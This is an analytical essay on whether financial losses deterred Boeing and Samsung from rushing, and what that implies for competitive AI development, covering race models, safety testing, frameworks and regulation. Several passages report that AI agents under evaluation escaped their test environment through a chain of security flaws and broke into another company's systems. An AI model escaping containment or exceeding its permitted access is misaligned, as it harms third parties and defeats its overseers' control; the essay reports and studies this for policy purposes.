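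Boeing's 2021 settlement was widely reported as $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of that was a fine. Another $500 million went to the victims' families and $1.77 billion to airlines, and Boeing could count what it had already paid the airlines towards their share. The fine equaled the amount Boeing had saved on simulators and was at the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range.

A fine of that size takes back the gain and does nothing more. If a company thinks prosecutors have a probability q of catching it, a fine F outweighs a gain G only when:

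q × F > G

A fine equal to the gain from misconduct can never deter a company, because the expected fine is never more than the gain. Boeing's 2025 agreement raised its total fine to $487.2 million, the legal maximum and twice the gain. A fine that size would deter a company that thought its chance of getting caught was above 50 percent.

Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement had two days left when the door plug blew out. The Justice Department said Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. ch-aviation credits the accident with reviving the prosecution, and it may well have made prosecutors look harder, but the department did not cite it as the breach.

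Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but O'Connor refused to approve the deal, so it was not a completed conviction, as some accounts treat it. He objected to the court's small role in choosing and supervising the monitor, and to language about diversity in the selection process. According to ABC News (2024), he wrote that the government's attempt to ensure that Boeing complied "has failed".

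The agreement that replaced the plea was in some ways easier on Boeing. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the company admitted the facts and agreed to pay the second half of the fine and another $444.5 million for the families. It also had to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, counting from July 2024. Boeing would have a compliance consultant of its choice instead of a monitor, as Fortune (2025) reported. The department said Boeing had made meaningful improvements and that the FAA would continue its closer oversight.

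O'Connor agreed with the families who opposed this deal that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal, but he concluded that he could not block the dismissal just because he disagreed with it. The Texas Lawbook reports that he called the government's worries about losing at trial "unserious" because prosecutors had a signed confession. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families had supported the deal and dozens more had not opposed it, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

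In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025 and that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the dismissal, without deciding whether the deal was a good one. It called the challenge to the 2021 agreement moot because Boeing's breach had already ended that agreement. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had told them in 2023 that they were too early. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

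Civil lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent than Boeing's two criminal agreements, which provide $944.5 million for the families of 346 people, or about $2.7 million per victim. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of one United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Shareholders have had less success. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an appeals court removed the class-action status of a lawsuit accusing Boeing of putting profit ahead of safety before the door-plug accident.

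### The 737 MAX in December 2026

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, seven years after Boeing had planned to start delivering it. The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, after a test programme that included nearly 1,000 flights. It was the first airliner the FAA approved under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Mike Sinnett, a senior vice-president, said in Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) that "certainty is more important than flow". Boeing had little choice, because it could not sell either model without the FAA's approval.

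The FAA has raised the production limit twice, from 38 aircraft a month to 42 and then to 47, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). Boeing has struggled to raise output to match, though it had already reached 47 a month in 2018. It delivered 32 MAX aircraft in October and 395 in the first ten months of the year, and expects to miss its goal of 500. KIRO 7's *Boeing’s 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025* (2026) attributes the delay to the Renton wing shop, which could not keep pace. According to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026), chief executive Kelly Ortberg has said that Boeing will need until some time in 2027 to show that it can sustain 47 a month.

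Boeing is also preparing a new 737 line in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA added the 737 to the factory's production certificate in November, but that Boeing must still complete an audit before it can deliver aircraft from there.

Boeing is building the MAX more slowly than it would like, mostly because of the FAA's production limit and a bottleneck in its wing shop. Its financial targets still depend on higher output. A better test of whether the losses made Boeing more willing to slow down will come when the wing shop catches up and managers have to decide whether to stop the line over a quality problem.

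### Why Samsung's recovery proves little

Samsung recovered within months, but a decade after the Note 7 recall, Boeing still needs the FAA's permission to speed up production. Part of the reason is that Boeing's failures killed 346 people. Samsung also replaces its main phones every year, so it could drop the Note 7. Airlines will fly the MAX for decades, and any new accident involving one reminds people of the earlier crashes.

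Boeing's customers have nonetheless come back. Ryan reports 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 alone, over 30 percent of all outstanding MAX orders, which implies a total of around 5,000. An airline that wants many aircraft of this size can realistically buy only from Boeing or Airbus, and Airbus has a waiting list of several years. Phone buyers could quickly switch to a rival, so market pressure should have disciplined Samsung more effectively than Boeing, and Samsung has not had another recall like the Note 7's.

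That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because such recalls were rare to begin with. Before the Note 7, Samsung had released 12 generations of its Galaxy S and Note phones without one. If each generation has a 1 in 13 chance of a disaster, the chance that the next eight, from the S8 to the Note 20, would all escape is:

(12/13)⁸ ≈ 0.53

Samsung would have had a slightly better than even chance of a clean record even if it had changed nothing. The battery check probably did help, since it tests for the right kind of fault. But the Galaxy S8+ had a similar battery layout, which suggests that Samsung didn't think it had to move away from the design.

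Samsung also didn't stay cautious about launch dates. It unveiled the Note 8 on 23 August 2017, about three weeks later in the year than the Note 7. The next three launches were on 9 August 2018, 7 August 2019 and 5 August 2020, moving almost back to the Note 7's date. Samsung may have started work on these phones earlier, so the dates don't prove that it tested them less.

The Galaxy Fold is stronger evidence that the Note 7 losses did not make Samsung slow down. Samsung planned to start selling this folding phone in April 2019, while Huawei was preparing one of its own. Reviewers' screens broke within days, and Samsung postponed the launch until September. Koh, who had apologized for the Note 7 two years earlier, admitted that he had pushed the Fold through before it was ready.

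## The case for treating the failures as a warning about AI

If losing billions of dollars did not reliably make Boeing or Samsung slow down, the fear of such a loss may not slow AI developers either. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued that economic incentives and regulation alone would not lead competing companies to build safe AI models, and gave the 737 MAX as their example. Later writers have used the MAX to support broader claims, some of which the Boeing record does not fully support. There is now direct evidence about AI launches too, including reports that safety tests were shortened to launch sooner, which nobody has documented at Boeing or Samsung.

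### How writers on AI have used the 737 MAX

The 2021 paper says that Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with its competitors, and that the crashes were a "direct result" of shortcuts and of pressure on inspectors. The first claim is fairly well supported, because competition from Airbus did determine which aircraft Boeing built. The second claim is too strong, because although some of Boeing's authorized representatives reported undue pressure, nobody has shown that it led any of them to approve MCAS.

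Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that engineers make about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They use it to argue that AI safety research should not wait. Boeing's choice of a re-engined 737 and its training promise to Southwest in 2011 fit this pattern, but its expansion of MCAS in 2016 does not.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the MAX with two other disasters it links to competition. One is the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in only 25 months as imported cars took more of its market. The other is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where the company had neglected maintenance and staff training as profits fell. Bhopal involved cost pressure but no launch. The paper also says that rivalry and time pressure led to MCAS. Rivalry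 did lead Boeing to use the larger engines that made MCAS necessary, but Boeing would have needed some remedy for their effect on handling even if it had spent ten years on the same aircraft.

The paper's evidence about AI comes from Microsoft. When the company launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella said, "A race starts today". Within weeks, its chatbot had threatened users. In an internal email, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Investigators published no message this blunt about speed written by a Boeing executive before the MAX's certification. But Schillace's email doesn't show that Microsoft skipped a test that would have caught the threats.

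After Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy drew on the case in *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024). The paper argues that AI executives may sincerely care about safety and still take shortcuts as a launch date approaches, so voluntary commitments are not enough. Boeing is an awkward example because the judge later rejected the plea agreement, and the deception concerned pilot training, which had more to do with cost than with a launch date.

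The crashes have also been used to support the opposite conclusion. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarises research on automation in aviation that found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety there. One reason was that a mistake could badly hurt a manufacturer, as the MAX had hurt Boeing. Another was that the industry discourages companies from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected and Airbus retracted it. The argument that mistakes badly hurt manufacturers looks weaker now that Boeing has thousands of MAX orders again.

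The literature on AI risk relies much more on the 737 MAX than on the Galaxy Note 7. That is understandable, since the Note 7 killed nobody and the evidence that Samsung rushed comes mostly from unnamed sources. But the Note 7 is the closer parallel in one way. AI companies, like phone makers, release new products at short intervals and with rivals' next releases in mind, while Boeing took almost six years to deliver the MAX.

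### Barkett's four mechanisms

The fullest comparison is by Barkett and colleagues, who argued in September 2026 that an AI company could complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster. They describe four mechanisms for this drift, illustrate them with the MAX, Challenger and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and look for each one in AI development.

Production pressure gives people a reason to treat safety work as an obstacle. The paper points to the A320neo and the appeal of modifying the 737 at Boeing, and to competition among a handful of AI companies and between the United States and China. It says that people who urge caution about AI now have to overcome the case for speed, much as their counterparts at NASA did. However, the works it cites for this are mostly theoretical or legal arguments about what competition might do. One of them, Felstead's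 *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), quotes the concern in OpenAI's charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", which is a good reason to look for such a race but not evidence that one is happening.

False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), another paper on the lessons of accidents for AI, offers a better Boeing example than Barkett and colleagues do. It says Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS had already worked on the KC-46 tanker. The tanker's version had safeguards that the MAX's lacked, so its record was little evidence that the MAX was safe.

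An AI company would make the same mistake if it relied on the record of one model to release a more capable one. Barkett and colleagues think this is happening, because each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. A short record is also weak evidence, as it was for Samsung's phones after the Note 7.

In the third mechanism, structural secrecy, information fails to reach the people who need it simply because an organization divides up its work. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it mainly with Three Mile Island, but the MAX is also an example, since Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. For AI, Barkett and colleagues point out that safety researchers, product teams and executives work apart, and they cite safety researchers who left and complained publicly that their companies put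 products first. But those complaints are about priorities, and overruling a warning is a different problem from never hearing it.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, for which the Boeing evidence is strongest. Boeing employees did much of the certification work, and congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether their models have passed. Barkett and colleagues call this the same self-certification that contributed to the MAX crashes. They add that the expertise needed to check the most advanced models accumulates inside the companies that build them. The FAA's small Boeing office had a similar problem.

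### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple model to show why a developer might knowingly accept more danger. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so giving up safety makes it faster. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much each one minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the result is:

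Chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en

The table gives some results with μ set at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No capabilities | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | No capabilities | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | No capabilities | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Every team's capability | 67% |

In the last row, knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a leader that can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is far ahead can be cautious and still stay in front.

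The Boeing case fits this model's account of competitive pressure better than its account of teams choosing to trade safety for speed. Orders for Airbus's planes pushed Boeing to take a quicker route to market. But the teams in the model know how much safety they are giving up, and Boeing's engineers apparently did not. Reading a second sensor would also probably have added little time if Boeing had planned for one from the start.

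*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model of an AI race, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. But Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance of capabilities safest, so theory does not settle whether rival companies should disclose their progress to each other.

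*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Boeing's position in 2011, behind Airbus, fits this pattern. But the game labelled one option "Unsafe", and nobody at Boeing had such a clear warning.

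Many experts also worry about racing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Their average forecast was a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations added no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When they assumed practical safeguards, the experts rated five risks above 10 percent, and competition was not one of them.

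### Shorter testing at OpenAI

The most direct evidence of launch pressure concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, cites a report that the company "pressured" its safety team to "speed through" tests to meet a launch date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a more general cut in OpenAI's safety testing time. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, summarised it as a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds from the same report that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. A current tester said this was the time to be more cautious. Because both articles draw on the Financial Times report, the three count as one source, and like Bloomberg's account of Samsung,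 that source relies on unnamed people.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI defended its testing by saying that automation had made it more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then the company's head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defence may be partly right, since a company whose tests find problems twice as fast can halve the testing time without adding risk. But going from six months to one week without adding risk would require tests that work about 26 times as fast. Automation might achieve that for questions a computer can mark, but it seems less likely to do so for problems nobody has thought to test for.

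A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model that its developers are still changing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS had a similar weakness, because it covered an earlier version than the one the FAA certified, and the changes between the two were very large. Whether OpenAI's changes matter depends on how the final models perform in the same tests.

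*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, quotes a 2026 memo by OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Chen wrote that demands on safety were growing because the company was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". He also announced that OpenAI's safety teams would report to a vice-president under him. Boeing, by contrast, separated its engineers from the business units after the crashes. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's research division is not a sales department, but it is still responsible for finishing models.

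### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have been unusually open about the effect of competition on their safety rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

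Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in its original 2023 policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

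Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a longer defence. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, and to match its competitors' precautions when all of them have strong ones. It would also "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances. The promise about a lead closely resembles the result in Armstrong's model, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

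Anthropic's reasoning may be correct. If one company stops alone, its competitors could carry on and the world might be no safer, just as Airbus would have kept selling the A320neo if Boeing had waited. But this reasoning is based on competition. Barkett and colleagues suggest that companies that are learning should revise their safety policies in response to new information about safety, while those whose standards are slipping should revise them after competitive events. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's abandoned promise both look more like responses to competition, although Anthropic's new policy also added regular public reports on risk.

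### Resignations and pauses

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Robinson is a better witness than the unnamed testers of 2025 because he gave his name and knew the launches well.

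Part of his criticism is about OpenAI's method, not its speed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI works by trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". A slow company would also have periodic failures if it learned about dangers mainly by releasing products.

Heidecke also left in 2026, and Gizmodo listed him after several other leaders of safety work at OpenAI who had left since May 2024. A departure by itself doesn't tell us much about testing, though the number of departures is striking. Heidecke had publicly defended the company's tests a year earlier.

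OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, had already given examples of the company slowing down when it thought this was necessary. The paper says OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale, and many other jobs remained paused until they met new security requirements. OpenAI says these measures were very costly and delayed its research.

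This is better than what Boeing did in 2018, when it kept the Renton factory running despite Pierson's warning and kept delivering aircraft after the Lion Air crash. A company that can stop for two weeks has some control over its pace, even under competition. But OpenAI is describing its own conduct, and it doesn't name any product it postponed releasing. It also acted after a serious failure and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. By Barkett's test, these changes look like learning.

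### From pressure to harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems, which prompted OpenAI's pauses. The incident is the obvious candidate for a harm caused by racing, and Barkett and colleagues cite it as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. But the agents were still in testing, so OpenAI had not released them too early.

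OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Boeing made a similar judgment about the low-speed MCAS. OpenAI does not say that this gap caused the incident, and engineers could leave such a gap even if their company had no competitor.

Blaming launch pressure would require evidence that someone at OpenAI had proposed wider monitoring or a more secure test environment, and that managers had postponed it to protect a release date. A company might also have limited monitoring to save money, even if it had no close rival. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

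## Where the comparison with AI fails

Investigators could say how far Boeing and Samsung had fallen below an acceptable level of safety. They could not do the same for OpenAI, even if they found that it had delayed better monitoring to protect a release date, because nobody has agreed what level is acceptable for AI. Other differences also weaken the comparison. Most make AI look more dangerous than the two cases suggest, but a few make it look safer.

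### Standards for failure

A phone battery must not burn, and a fault that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a similar example from British nuclear power, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. They promise extra safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as give serious help with a cyberattack, but the thresholds don't limit how often those safeguards may fail.

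Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If a company used its rivals' released models as the baseline, every release would make the next one easier to justify. NASA's engineers did something similar when they compared new O-ring damage with damage they had already accepted.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4 percent for how well it set a risk tolerance. The developer had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk uses of AI. For jobs such as emergency response, where people used to rely on human instinct, there is also no accident record from which to derive an acceptable rate.

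A numerical standard did not prevent the MAX crashes, because Boeing put MCAS in the wrong hazard class and then met the target for that class. But under that standard, an engineer worried about the single sensor could argue for a catastrophic rating, which would have ruled it out. AI has no such standard, so an engineer with a similar worry has a weaker argument, which makes AI more dangerous.

### Finding the cause

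After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million looking for the fuselage on the ocean floor. They learned that ice had made the speed sensors malfunction and that the autopilot had disengaged, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. Investigators likewise traced the MAX crashes to MCAS and its sensor, and the Note 7 fires to bent foil and bad welds, so Boeing and Samsung knew what to change.

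An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from code written line by line, and researchers can explain only parts of it. Barkett and colleagues concede that the theory they apply to AI companies was built around physical engineering, where people can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion. With AI, it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal. They think this adds to the danger because people cannot correct problems they cannot see.

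AI developers have one advantage over Boeing, which could not repeat a crash to study it. They can run the same model thousands of times and record everything it does. OpenAI, for example, reported that its agents had escaped in July 2026 by exploiting a chain of security flaws. Developers can therefore often establish what a model did, but they have more trouble establishing why. Until they know why, they cannot be sure that a fix has removed the cause.

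Aviation also had many accidents to learn from. About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents (Higgins, 2025, *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*). AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way, and Barkett and colleagues want an independent body like the NTSB to investigate these failures and publish its findings. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone or permanently took control away from humanity.

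### Recalls and copies

A closed AI model is safer than a phone in this respect, because the company runs it on its own computers and can switch it off for every customer at once. Samsung had to collect its phones one by one, and in January 2017 about 4 percent of them, or 120,000, were still missing. If no more than 50 in a million burned, those phones would cause at most about six fires.

Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it without anyone monitoring them. A phone recall that misses a few phones leaves little danger, but a single remaining copy of a model can be copied any number of times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI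 Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends testing for the worst misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the model to do harm.

Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that they are six months to a year behind, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). That gives developers and governments some time to discover a danger in a closed model before an open one has it too. But the gap can be much smaller for a particular skill. In August 2025 OpenAI found that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points lower than its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

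### Frequent updates

Regulators kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months, while an AI company can change a model or its safeguards within days. How much this helps depends on how quickly a flaw does harm. Suppose a company releases 12 versions a year, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious flaw, and fixes every flaw in a week. The chance of at least one flawed version in a year is:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

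Suppose a company releases 12 versions of an AI product a year, each with a 2 percent chance of a flaw that takes a week to fix. Its customers would use a flawed version for an average of 12 × 0.02 × 7 ≈ 1.7 days a year. Another company might release a single version with a 5 percent chance of a flaw that takes a year to fix. It would be less likely to release a flawed product, but its customers would be exposed for about 18 days on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why frequent updates make AI safer when harm builds up over time, as it did with the Note 7 fires. If a flaw could do irreparable damage within a week, the company with 12 releases would be more dangerous.

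Each update also changes the tested product, as Boeing changed MCAS after assessing it. Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, with clear rules for withdrawing them. A company would move to the next stage only with positive evidence of safety, and the people able to stop a release would not report to those who wanted to ship it.

### Old and new regulators

The FAA had weakened its oversight by delegating so much of it to Boeing, but Boeing still needed the FAA's approval to sell the MAX. AI companies in the United States face no comparable requirement. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside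 auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model with access to the source code, and require a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's owner, Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

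These are strong powers, but the Commission mostly uses them after a company has acted. A developer must notify it of the most advanced models and assess their risks, but doesn't need its approval to release them, whereas Boeing had to make the case that its aircraft was safe. The Commission describes informal talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". To go further and require a company to reduce a risk, it has to show that the model may be dangerous. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, its own evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger to the whole EU.

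It also has few people to do this. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated work had only 45, but it oversaw one manufacturer, and engineers understood the product much better.

The European Commission's first test in enforcing the AI Act concerns agents that broke into other organizations while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, and formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape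 during testing. Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk. If they don't count, the Commission will have little power over testing, which is when these failures happened.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could work for a closed model but would not retrieve copies of an open one. New regulators have not had decades to grow too trusting of the companies they oversee, but for now their inexperience and the lack of an approval step make AI more dangerous than the Boeing case suggests.

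### Who pays for a disaster

Boeing and Samsung paid for much of the damage they caused, apart from the deaths, which no payment could make good. An AI catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest. In the earlier model of testing time, a company that stands to lose L from a defect accepts a remaining risk of c/(kL). Suppose it can lose no more than its assets, A, while society as a whole would lose S. If a day's delay costs society the same as it costs the company, the company accepts too much risk by a factor of:

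c/(kA) ÷ c/(kS) = S/A

If a company has $500 billion in assets and a disaster costs $10 trillion, the cost is 20 times the company's assets. This can happen even if nobody at the company makes a mistake.

Even for smaller accidents, victims may struggle to hold a developer responsible. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI companies disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for anyone to establish liability. They propose documentation requirements based partly on the rules for nuclear energy and aviation software. Better records would help victims win compensation, but a developer might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

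A global catastrophe caused by one AI company would also harm its rivals and could ruin them. Airbus, by contrast, did not bear Boeing's losses from the MAX crashes, and Apple could sell iPhones to people who returned their Note 7s.

### What drives the race

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this shared danger in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, but finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Going slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

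A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle. For a racing company:

Hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects a preference for earning money sooner. N is the number of companies, and (N − 1)r appears because each one ignores the harm that its speed could do to the others. The remaining term is the contest itself, in which κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle in percent a month is:

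0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3

If the companies had to follow a common rule that maximized their joint value, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent, because they would count all the danger they pose to one another and a delay would not change who won.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
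| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down a little and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57 percent. This partly supports Anthropic's argument against stopping alone, although the reduction is still worth having.

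The figures for the race are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two terms could not explain. It explains 65 percent of the extra danger from racing, averaged over the two orders of removing the contest and the ignored harm. That share falls to 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent.

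The model is more useful for comparing remedies. The White House accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. If its audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The companies would also race faster, which would offset part of the gain, much as Rasmussen expected people to use up a larger safety margin.

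If the companies published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies keep some research private, and a model cannot be recalled once its weights are published. The best remedy for the race would therefore prevent a recall, which is the best remedy for a dangerous product.

Shared danger gives AI companies a reason for caution that Boeing and Airbus lacked, but each company still considers only its own share of the loss. The model also leaves out losses to the public, so even its common rule serves only the companies' interests. AI looks clearly more dangerous than the 737 MAX and Note 7 cases in terms of who bears the losses.

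### A more hopeful study of aviation

The earlier finding that competition was unlikely to overwhelm safety in aviation comes from Will Hunt's 2020 study, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*. Hunt interviewed people in the industry about how it was adopting AI. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, companies were using AI for jobs such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, but not giving it full control of a flight. Military aviation was even more cautious. Certification took so long that investments in AI were slow to pay off, and companies hesitated to use AI commercially before regulators had set standards.

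The MAX does not refute Hunt's finding. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in Hunt's sense. Boeing could present it as part of an older function, which would have been much harder with a neural network. Hunt also took the crashes into account.

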